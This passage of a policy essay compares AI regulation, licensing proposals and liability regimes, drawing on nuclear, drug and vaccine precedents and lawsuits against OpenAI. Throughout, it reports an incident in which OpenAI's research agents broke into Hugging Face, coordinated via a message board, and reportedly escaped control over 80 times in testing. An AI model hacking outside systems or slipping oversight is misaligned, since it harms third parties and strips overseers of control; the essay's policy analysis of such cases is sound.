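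The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which makes OpenAI's case legally difficult because it mainly involved an unreleased research model. Bloomberg's sources think the break-ins could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but lawyers contest that reading (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). If the lawyers are right, the Commission cannot penalise a dangerous experiment, even though it can recall a product that has hurt nobody.

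### Three American proposals

The United States has no federal AI regulator, but an informal arrangement serves some of the same functions. An executive order asks companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them to the public, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In August 2026, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing such models but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls this a "de facto" licensing system and points out that outsiders do not know which models it covers.

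The White House has also set up a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). On 3 December the force and the companies agreed on deadlines for September's non-binding accord, including the end of the month for hiring outside safety auditors (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026, quoting the announcement from Semafor).

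Three bills in Congress would replace this with legal powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing system for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
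| Who would test models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Approval before release | Not required, but the government could block a dangerous model | Required for advanced models | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block one |
| Most distinctive feature | No binding federal safety standards | A full licensing system | Limits on how fast capabilities may grow |
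| Status on 4 December 2026 | Revised House bill, led by a Democrat | Introduced in the Senate by a Democrat on 3 December | House discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican |

The SAFE AI Act would regulate more of what happens inside AI companies than the other bills would. Evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally and before release, and the regulator could demand "meaningful human oversight" of development. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. They consider the act the strongest of the bills, but note that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most provisions would start in July 2028, although the power to issue emergency orders would start almost at once.

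The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 shows in more detail how an emergency power might work. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The company could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $10 million a day.

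The July bill defined "catastrophic" as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. Nothing OpenAI or Hugging Face has disclosed about the break-in comes close to that. An official who learned of the agents' message board in June would have had to argue that something far worse was about to happen. The power might have been useless in the case that made people want it, though other parts of the bill, such as outside audits, could have helped.

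The July bill also covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). The regulator could raise that threshold but not lower it. Raising it would spare developers from rules for models that were no longer among the largest, but if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation, the law would not cover those models.

All three proposals will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state laws. According to Hashim and Irwin, the draft seemed far from agreement in October.

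### Testing institutes are not regulators

Some governments already employ people who know how to test advanced models. Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) study what models can do and how their safeguards fail. They can advise but not order a company to delay a release, and they depend on companies for access to models. In April 2024 Politico reported that most leading developers had not yet let the British institute test models before release, five months after agreeing in principle that governments should do so. By the end of that year the British and American institutes had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

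This weakness has some advantages. An institute can change a test in a week, without the public consultation that a binding rule requires, and engineers may speak more freely to people who cannot fine their employer. But an institute that finds something alarming has to rely on the company's goodwill or on a minister to act.

The SAFE AI Act would give CAISI real powers that it may not be ready for. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes that CAISI exists only because the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, created it. A later secretary could therefore close it unless Congress wrote it into law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that requiring approval before release would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every new model.

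All three bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business. This would also create a conflict of interest like that of the AEC, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. When Lutnick set up CAISI within the department in 2025, he gave it the job of guarding American companies against "burdensome" foreign regulation as well as testing their models. An independent agency would avoid the conflict, although it would probably take longer to set up.

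### Should developers need a licence?

OpenAI publicly supported licensing for powerful models in 2023, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recalls, before the political mood turned against regulation. The case for requiring a licence before release depends on six premises:

1. Some models could do severe and permanent harm soon after release.
2. Experts can detect enough of the danger beforehand.
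3. A public body would judge more impartially than the developer, or a firm the developer pays.
4. It could decide quickly enough.
5. The burden on smaller developers would be worth bearing.
6. The government would not misuse the power.

People who think lawsuits are enough reject the first premise, at least for most harms. The premise is most plausible for models with downloadable weights, since nobody can take back a file that strangers have copied. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, though that may be too late if someone has already used the model to make a weapon.

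AI differs most from medicine on the second premise, *expertise*. The FDA could demand controlled trials in 1962 because statisticians and doctors had already worked out how to run them. There is no equally trusted method for testing AI. A regulator could still license it, as the AEC licensed reactors when its chief outside adviser admitted that deciding whether the hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment". But the regulator would need people whose judgment deserves trust, and AI companies can pay them far more than a government does. It helps a little that there are only about five frontier laboratories, by the Institute for Security and Technology's count, so one strong team of government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

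*Capture* means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this normally happens, because companies care intensely about the rules for their industry while voters hardly notice them. AI companies are trying to influence the rules for AI. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says that a leaked draft Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and arguably likely to make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

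However, leaving assessment to the companies also creates a conflict of interest. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that claims about AI safety still rest on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose. The July FRONTIER Act would have improved on this by licensing the independent organisations, but each developer would still have hired its own, much as steamboat owners once paid their inspectors. An official inside the company, as in the SAFE AI Act, does not depend on it for fees but may become too close to its staff. The NRC keeps inspectors at each nuclear plant and moves them after several years to avoid this problem. Capture is therefore a reason to be careful about who pays and appoints the assessors, but a poor one for leaving the decision to the companies.

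Both sides have a point about speed. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI policy group Fathom, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that freezing "the perfect rules" in law will not work, and wants competing private verifiers whom the government holds to account. If reviewing an AI model took about ten months, as a standard FDA review does, a developer releasing a model every four months would have two newer ones ready before the first review ended. But Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that government must have the final authority over standards because developers have retreated from their own commitments. Keeping the tests out of the law itself, as is done with technical standards, would meet part of Freedman's objection.

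A licence for release, however quickly decided, would not cover a model that never goes on sale, and it would have had no effect on the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If the greatest danger comes while companies are still training and testing their models, regulators have to decide earlier, with even less evidence. They could adapt the AEC's two-step system, requiring one permission to begin a large training run and another to use the result. The AEC's history suggests, however, that a company that has already spent billions will push hard for the second permission.

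Opponents also worry about *barriers to entry*. Established companies can afford lawyers and outside assessors, but newcomers may not be able to, so licensing could protect the companies it is meant to restrain. Narayanan and Kapoor object that it would concentrate AI in fewer hands, which also makes society more fragile because a flaw in one model then affects nearly everyone. The July FRONTIER Act tried to address the first worry with tiers. Only a developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have had to hire an independent organisation for continuing checks, which would have exempted almost every start-up. But size is an imperfect guide to danger. Massengill, for example, was not one of the largest drug companies. Exempting small developers is safer while dangerous models remain very expensive to build. Open-weight developers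 would still have a special problem, because they cannot promise to recall a model they have released.

The last premise concerns *concentrated state power*. A government that decides which models people may use could favour friendly companies, punish critics or keep the best systems for its own police and army. This objection is serious, but it applies at least as strongly to the present American arrangement. A company that displeases the White House under an unpublished framework does not know exactly which rule it has broken or where to appeal. The July FRONTIER Act, by contrast, required written reasons, time limits and court review. Those safeguards depend on the courts and on officials following them, and an agency whose head the president can dismiss at will remains open to pressure. Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly demands that penalties not depend on "political whims".

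Of the six premises, the second and fourth are the weakest for AI today. This supports starting with a narrow power to stop the most dangerous models and inspectors who can see what happens before release, then adding full licensing if the tests become good enough to justify it.

### Could existing agencies do the job?

Some people would rather not create an AI regulator. The British government took this view in a 2023 policy paper, which gave existing regulators a set of shared principles to apply in their own fields. Supporters argue that AI is dangerous mainly through its uses, and that people who understand hospitals or aircraft can judge those uses better than a new agency of AI specialists. Two US agencies have already regulated uses of AI without a new AI law. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer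 law, banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition to catch shoplifters, after its system had led to false accusations against many customers.

This approach avoids most of the objections to licensing, since it creates no single gatekeeper and places few demands on small developers outside regulated fields. It works best once a model has become a product with a known purpose. Its weakness is that each agency may see only part of a problem that starts in the model. If the same fault in a model leads to a wrong dose in a hospital and a wrong payment at a bank, the medical regulator can question the hospital's supplier and the banking regulator can question the bank, but neither may have the power to make the developer fix the model. A testing institute could help by advising all the regulators.

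These agencies also would not normally inspect a laboratory where a company is training a general-purpose model. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, the incident did not involve medicine, driving or lending. Police can investigate a break-in and courts can hear claims for the damage, but another body needs the power to examine the next test before it starts.

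## Liability, insurance and compensation

*Liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm. A court can impose it even if regulators did not foresee the accident and had no right to inspect the laboratory where it happened. A company that expects to pay for its accidents has an incentive to prevent them. The strength of this incentive depends largely on what victims have to prove.

### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

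Under *negligence*, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and the failure caused the harm. Under *strict liability*, it pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. American courts have long applied strict liability to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite.

Suppose a company's delivery robots injure pedestrians, at a cost to the victims of $100,000 a year. Better sensors would cost $40,000 a year and cut that harm to $30,000. A court applying negligence would probably find the company careless if it went without them, because they cost less than the $70,000 of harm they prevent, and would make it pay that $70,000. The company's yearly costs would be:

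| | Without the sensors | With the sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $70,000 | $40,000 |
| Strict liability | $100,000 | $40,000 + $30,000 = $70,000 |
| Strict liability, but only one victim in five sues | $20,000 | $40,000 + $6,000 = $46,000 |

If every victim sues, the company saves $30,000 by fitting the sensors under either rule. The rules differ in who pays for the injuries that the sensors don't prevent. Under negligence the victims bear that cost, so a robot service that made a profit of $20,000 a year would continue even though it still did $30,000 of harm. Under strict liability the company would have to pay for that harm, so the service would lose money and the company would have to raise its prices, find a safer robot or close. The economist Steven Shavell set out this difference in 1980.

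Under strict liability, a court also does not have to decide what a careful robot company would do, which is hard when the technology is new. Under negligence, common practice in the industry is evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owner of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. An AI company could likewise be found negligent even if it showed that its competitors also release products first and fix them later.

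*Product liability* makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products. Justice Roger Traynor of California argued for it in 1944, after a bottle of Coca-Cola exploded in a waitress's hand. An injury can ruin the person who suffers it, but the manufacturer can insure against it and spread the cost over all its customers. California adopted the rule in 1963 and most other states followed.

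In practice, strict product liability is only partly strict. If one bottle in a million has weak glass, the manufacturer pays, however good its quality control. But if the complaint is about the design of every bottle, or about a missing warning, most American courts ask whether the manufacturer could reasonably have done better, which is close to a negligence test. Mistakes by AI models mostly raise questions of design, so a claimant may need experts and the developer's internal records to show that a safer model was possible.

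### When victims cannot prove who hurt them

In the last row of the table, most victims do not sue. The company would then spend $46,000 a year with the sensors and $20,000 without them, so it has no financial reason to fit them. People harmed by a diffuse cause often do not know that anyone harmed them, and those who do know may still lose in court.

A claimant normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 people get a certain cancer, but 14 in every 10,000 get it among those who breathe a factory's fumes. The fumes caused four of the 14 cases, but nobody can tell which four, so each patient can show only a 29% chance that the factory is to blame, and all 14 lose. If the fumes raised the figure to 21, each patient could show a 52% chance, and the factory might have to pay for all 21 cases, though it caused only 11.

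Even a claimant who wins may get little. Johns-Manville, the largest American maker of asbestos products, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of claims from people with lung disease. The trust that took over these claims ran short of money, and in the 1990s it cut payments to a tenth of each claim's value.

### Market-share liability for DES

The Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) dealt with victims who knew which product had hurt them but not who had made it. About 200 American companies had made DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages until the FDA ended that use in 1971. Some daughters of women who took it developed a fast-spreading cancer at least 10 or 12 years later. Judith Sindell, who had a malignant tumour removed, sued on behalf of herself and others. All the companies used the same formula, and pharmacists filled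 prescriptions with whatever brand they had in stock, so Sindell could not identify the maker of her mother's tablets. The trial court dismissed her case for that reason.

A 1948 California case offered some help. The court had held two hunters liable after both fired carelessly towards a third man and nobody could tell whose shot had hit his eye. Each hunter had to pay unless he could prove that the shot was not his. But both hunters were defendants, while Sindell's appeal involved only five of some 200 companies, and the one that made her mother's tablets might not have been among them.

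The court therefore created a new rule, by four votes to three. If a claimant sues the makers of a "substantial" share of the DES that her mother might have taken, each must pay a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proves that it could not have made the tablets her mother took. One company had already left the case by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born.

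Suppose a claimant loses $1 million and one maker had 20% of the market, so it owes her $200,000. There is an 80% chance that its tablets did not injure her, so the result is probably wrong in her case. Over many cases, the errors largely cancel out. If 100 daughters each lost $1 million, this maker's tablets probably injured about 20 of them. It would pay $200,000 in each of the 100 cases, or $20 million in all, which is about what it would have owed if the maker of each claimant's tablets had been known.

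Justice Frank Richardson, dissenting, objected that companies would have to pay without proof that they had probably caused the injury. He also thought the rule was unfair to other accident victims. Someone hit by a car can sue only the driver, who may have no money, while Sindell could choose her defendants from a whole industry. The majority had said a "substantial" share of the market did not have to mean 75% or 80%, but it set no minimum. Richardson expected the companies that California courts could reach to end up paying for those they could not.

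In 1985 the Supreme Court of California decided that a single company with 10% of the market did not have a substantial share, and in 1988 it decided that each company owes only its own share of the damages. If the companies in court account for 70% of the market, a claimant with a $1 million loss now gets $700,000. Several other states adopted versions of this market-share rule for the drug DES, but American courts have mostly refused to extend it to products that differ more from one maker to another, such as guns and asbestos.

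If criminals use AI to imitate people's voices, victims may be unable to show which model produced a particular call. Most chatbots do not raise this problem, because a record of the conversation identifies the product. Market-share liability would divide the damages among developers according to their share of the market. Suppose five developers each have a fifth of the market, and one of them pays for safeguards that prevent $10 million of fraud. Its own bill would fall by only $2 million, while its four competitors would save the other $8 million, so every developer would have a reason to leave the spending to the others. Makers of the drug DES had less of this incentive, because their tablets were identical and the main way to do less harm was to sell less.

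### Nuclear companies pay for one another's accidents

Pooled liability deals with a defendant that cannot pay. The United States has used it for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), reactor owners must accept all liability for nuclear damage to the public, and after a severe release of radiation they give up most of their legal defences. Money for the victims comes from two layers:

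1. Each nuclear site must carry $500 million of private insurance, the most that insurers will sell.
2. If the damage is greater, the owner of every large reactor in the country contributes equally, up to $158 million per reactor, or $165.9 million with a surcharge.

In February 2025 there were 95 such reactors, so the two layers could provide about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that. Congress would have to decide whether to pay the rest, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

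A nuclear accident that did $10 billion of damage would use up the site's $500 million of insurance and leave $9.5 billion to be shared among reactor owners, or $100 million for each reactor. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so the last victims might wait just over four years for their money. Nobody has yet called on these shared payments, which form the second layer of cover. The largest payments so far, after Three Mile Island, came to about $71 million.

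Critics call the cap on nuclear liability a subsidy, because it spares the industry the cost of insuring against the worst accidents. Press estimates put the damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for a similar accident at three American reactors on one site would be $47.8 billion. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at only about $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant. But any such estimate depends on a guess about how often disasters will happen, and a small yearly subsidy does not help people whose losses are above the cap.

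Supporters reply that victims get a guaranteed source of money without having to prove fault. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* adds that the cap helped to attract private investment. The pool also gives each company a financial interest in how the others run their plants, which fits with the industry's practice of inspecting its members. But equal sharing by itself weakens the incentive to be careful. Although the owner of a failed reactor loses an expensive plant, it contributes no more to the second layer than the owner of the safest reactor in the country.

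An AI pool would have far fewer members than the nuclear one. If five developers shared the same $9.5 billion, each would owe $1.9 billion, and the one that caused the disaster might be unable to pay its share. Congress capped nuclear liability because companies were unwilling to build reactors without a cap. That argument is weaker for AI, because companies have already built their models without one.

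### Compensation without fault for vaccine injuries

Some schemes pay victims without a finding that any company did wrong. In the early 1980s American parents sued the makers of the whooping cough vaccine, which they blamed for brain damage in their children. Most of the research since then has contradicted their claim, but the cost of the lawsuits drove manufacturers out of the market, and for a time in 1984 only one company was distributing the vaccine. Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986 to keep vaccines available and pay the few people they injure. It opened in 1988.

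Under the US vaccine injury programme, a family files its claim against the federal government instead of the manufacturer, and a special judge decides it. An official table lists injuries and the time within which each must begin, such as a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus vaccine. If the claim matches the table, the judge presumes that the vaccine caused the injury unless the government shows another cause. Otherwise, the family must prove that the vaccine caused it. The programme pays for medical care and lost earnings, and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. It usually pays the family's lawyer too, even if the claim fails.

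The US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program is funded by a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, so the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella carries a tax of $2.25. By 2025 people had filed more than 28,000 claims, and the program had paid more than $5 billion to about 12,000 of them, or roughly one person for every million doses. The fund had a surplus of about $4 billion, and vaccine makers no longer had to fear bankruptcy from lawsuits.

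Congress wanted the US vaccine injury compensation programme to decide claims within 240 days, but its auditor, GAO, found in 2014 that most claims filed since 1999 had taken several years. The limit on compensation for pain and suffering has stayed at $250,000 since 1986, while prices have more than doubled. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that the law behind the programme also bars lawsuits claiming that a manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine. The tax that funds the programme is the same for safer and riskier vaccines, so the programme gives manufacturers almost no reason to improve their products, and medicines regulators have to press them to do so.

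A fund of this kind would suit AI injuries that are easy to recognise, such as being hit by a delivery robot. A table of covered injuries would be much harder to write for chatbots, since depression and bad financial decisions have many causes and do not appear within hours of use. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) also questions whether the public should underwrite private technology that does not clearly benefit everyone as vaccination does. Paying for the fund with a tax on AI companies would meet much of that objection. But vaccine makers were shielded from most liability only after they already needed the FDA's approval for every product. AI developers in America have no such regulator, and giving them the same protection from lawsuits would remove one of the few pressures on them to make their products safe.

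### Europe's new product rules and the directive it withdrew

The European Union proposed two liability laws for AI in 2022 and adopted one, the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and its maker must pay for harm caused by a defect even if the maker was not careless. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If a case is so technical that the claimant would struggle to prove it, the court can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

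These rules would help a patient injured by an AI medical device but not Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim and most of the agents that attacked the company ran on a research model that OpenAI had never put on the market. The directive also does not cover purely financial losses, discrimination or free software that nobody supplies commercially.

The other proposal, the AI Liability Directive, covered fault-based claims, which both businesses and individuals can bring. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's carelessness had caused what the AI did. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims whose claims fall outside the product liability rules therefore depend on national law, and often have to prove both that the company was careless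 and that this caused the harm.

The summer's break-ins revived the argument. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, reports that several members of the European Parliament, among them Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, see gaps in the law that leave people and European businesses without full protection when large companies' experiments go wrong. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, maintains that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. But a fine under the Act would not go to the people or businesses that a developer's agents had hacked.

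National law also handles cross-border claims poorly. Tran gives the example of a firm in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a free American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a patient can probably sue the local firm, but the American developer's liability is unsettled, and the local firm may have little money.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

In America, courts are deciding the rules case by case. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", not a case of machines going rogue, because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted that it lost control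 of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

One of California's two main legal claims is that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by misleading the public about its safeguards. The other is that the company's practices are a *public nuisance*, a legal term for conduct that interferes with the rights of the whole community, such as blocking a road. The Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

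*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for such a company. If it counted a violation for every customer who saw a misleading promise, the penalties could be enormous. The order to change OpenAI's practices may matter more than the penalties in either case.

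Public nuisance law is useful against diffuse harm because the state does not have to trace each injury to its source. California counties used it against lead paint makers without having to show whose paint was on which wall, and in 2019, after 19 years of litigation, three companies agreed to pay $305 million. Other courts think this stretches nuisance law too far. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers because it did not think nuisance law should cover the sale of legal products. That objection is weaker in California's case against OpenAI, which is about the company's own conduct.

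Most of the other cases concern chatbots. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 complaints in two days of October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, who allege that OpenAI promised safety while ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage violence and suicide. Iowa added a claim about the testing of autonomous agents. Four other complaints came from individuals, and one was a proposed class action over children's data. Florida had sued in June for negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, among other claims, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

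These claimants have an advantage over the DES daughters because they know which product was involved and often have full transcripts of the conversations. They still have to show that the chatbot, and not an illness or another person, caused the harm. In a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports.

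A law known as Section 230 generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, but Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have refused to apply it to what chatbots write. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, but only where the claims concerned the app's design. Character.AI later settled. Settlements compensate families sooner but leave other developers without a ruling on what the law requires of them.

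### What insurers will and will not cover

Insurance can make liability more effective, because an insurer that expects to pay for accidents will charge careless customers more or refuse to cover them. An insurer can only do this if it can estimate the risk, and some have decided that they cannot do so for AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several insurers, including Great American and W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators to approve policies that exclude claims involving AI. From January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American industry, offered insurers optional clauses that exclude injuries and losses from generative AI.

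Other insurers see a new market. Tran notes that major insurers are piloting cover for losses from chatbots' false statements, where it is fairly easy to identify the victim and measure the loss. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay if an AI tool performs much worse than it did at the start. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that launched the same year, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits, an approach similar to that of boiler insurers in the nineteenth century.

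Insurers' greatest difficulty is that many customers use the same few models. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000 through a fault in their AI. If the faults are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, totaling $10 million, and charge each firm a little over $1,000. If all 10,000 firms use one model, and a fault in it affects them all at once once a century on average, the average annual cost is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in the year of the fault. It would need to hold far more money in reserve and charge much more, or stay out of the market.

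Developers can buy only limited insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new risks from AI, though one source put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is less than the cover a single American nuclear site must carry. American home and business policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but the Price-Anderson Act ensures that victims can claim compensation elsewhere. No similar arrangement exists for the AI claims that insurers now exclude.

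### Can liability replace regulation?

In 1984 Shavell compared liability with safety regulation and found that each has two advantages. Companies usually know more than officials about their own risks, so it makes sense to let them choose the precautions and pay for mistakes. Lawsuits also cost money only when something goes wrong, while a regulator has to inspect careful companies too. But liability works badly if a company cannot pay for all the harm it might do or if victims are unlikely to sue, whereas regulation does not depend on the company's ability to pay or on lawsuits by victims.

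The case for relying on liability is stronger for AI than for most technologies, because AI changes every few months, tests are immature and developers know far more than any government. A regulator may keep requiring the wrong precaution for years, while a developer that has to pay for its accidents can adopt a better one as soon as it finds it. Courts can also hear cases about matters outside a regulator's powers. California, for example, is suing over the kind of research that Europe's AI Act exempts. Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over documents that the public would otherwise never see.

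Supporters of regulation argue that damages, like fines, come too late to save a life, and that a court may take ten years to decide what the law required of a model that nobody uses any more. A company racing its competitors may also care more about next year's sales than about a judgment many years away. Some AI systems might have no owner to sue. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard to classify AI as medieval English law classified animals. A dog's owner was responsible for it and had to control a more dangerous dog more closely. Nobody was responsible for wolves, so people hunted them. In this scheme the wolves are powerful agents that operate without meaningful human control, and a rule that makes owners pay has no effect on them.

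Liability is hardest to apply to a catastrophe that costs more than the company responsible is worth. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a one in 1,000 risk each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and could remove the risk for $300 million a year. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, so removing the risk is worthwhile for society. But the developer can lose no more than its $100 billion, which makes its own expected loss $100 million a year. On average, it saves $200 million a year by taking the risk. Strict liability does not change this calculation, and compulsory insurance helps only up to the amount that insurers and the industry can pay. Even the nuclear industry's liability pool would cover less than 2% of such a disaster.

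To get round this, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award extra, punitive damages when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a huge one. Suppose the same developer has 100 small accidents, on average, for every catastrophe. If it had to pay an extra $9 billion for each small accident, over time it would pay the $900 billion that it could never pay after the catastrophe itself, and the $300 million precaution would be well worth the money. The Hugging Face break-in is the kind of warning Weil has in mind.

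The idea is ingenious but would be hard for courts to apply. Nobody knows how many small accidents there would be for each catastrophe, or whether there would be any. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that they should rarely exceed nine times the victim's loss. An award of $9 billion for an accident that did $1 million of damage would be 9,000 times the loss. Legislators would have to change the law first, and if they were willing to do that, they could more simply require the precaution. Liability can therefore support regulation of catastrophic risks but cannot replace it.

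Ordinary lawsuits don't work when harm is spread thinly over millions of people. If an AI shopping assistant steers 50 million people towards slightly worse deals and costs each of them $2, the total is $100 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $2. A class action can combine the claims, but many companies' terms of service require customers to bring disputes individually before a private arbitrator, and American courts generally enforce such terms.

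State attorneys general can fill much of this gap. They do not need a client with a large loss, and they can seek penalties and court orders on behalf of everyone, which places them between a claimant and a regulator. They still have to show that the company broke a law. That is easier if the company lied about its prices than if its product made people slightly worse at thinking for themselves, a harm also alleged in the October complaints against OpenAI. They also need evidence, which even a subpoena may not produce. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

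## Duties to investigate, disclose and report

A subpoena can produce only evidence that somebody has collected. If nobody has measured what a product does to people, whether it can be sold depends on the law's default. In safety decisions, the *burden of proof* is the job of producing enough evidence to change that default. One rule allows a product to be sold until somebody shows that it is harmful, while the opposite rule keeps it off the market until its maker shows that it is safe.

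When a product's safety is uncertain, either allowing it or keeping it off sale can be the more expensive mistake, depending on the chance of harm. Suppose a new fuel additive would save drivers $100 million a year if harmless, but do $900 million a year more damage than good if harmful. At a 10% chance of harm, the expected gain and loss are equal, because 90% of $100 million equals 10% of $900 million. At 20%, keeping the additive off sale saves an average of $100 million a year. At 5%, it costs an average of $50 million a year.

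This calculation takes the chance of harm as given, but the rule also affects how soon anyone finds out whether a product is harmful. If a product can be sold until it is proven harmful, its maker keeps earning money while the doubt lasts and has little reason to pay for a study that might end it. A maker that cannot yet sell its product wants an answer quickly, though it also wants a favourable one. Who holds the data matters just as much, since a public agency cannot prove harm from records it has never seen.

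For 40 years, American regulators needed evidence about an existing chemical before they could make a company test it. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left about 62,000 such chemicals on the market. To require tests of one, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that many people were exposed to it, which was hard to do without test results. By 2005 the agency had required tests of fewer than 200. In 2016 Congress made tests easier to order. The European Union had already shifted the burden of providing safety data to companies in 2007, under a rule known as "no data, no market".

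### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a little tetraethyl lead in petrol stopped engines from knocking, a fault that wastes power. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. The new petrol went on sale in February 1923, and the following year General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed a company to sell the additive under the name Ethyl, which didn't mention lead.

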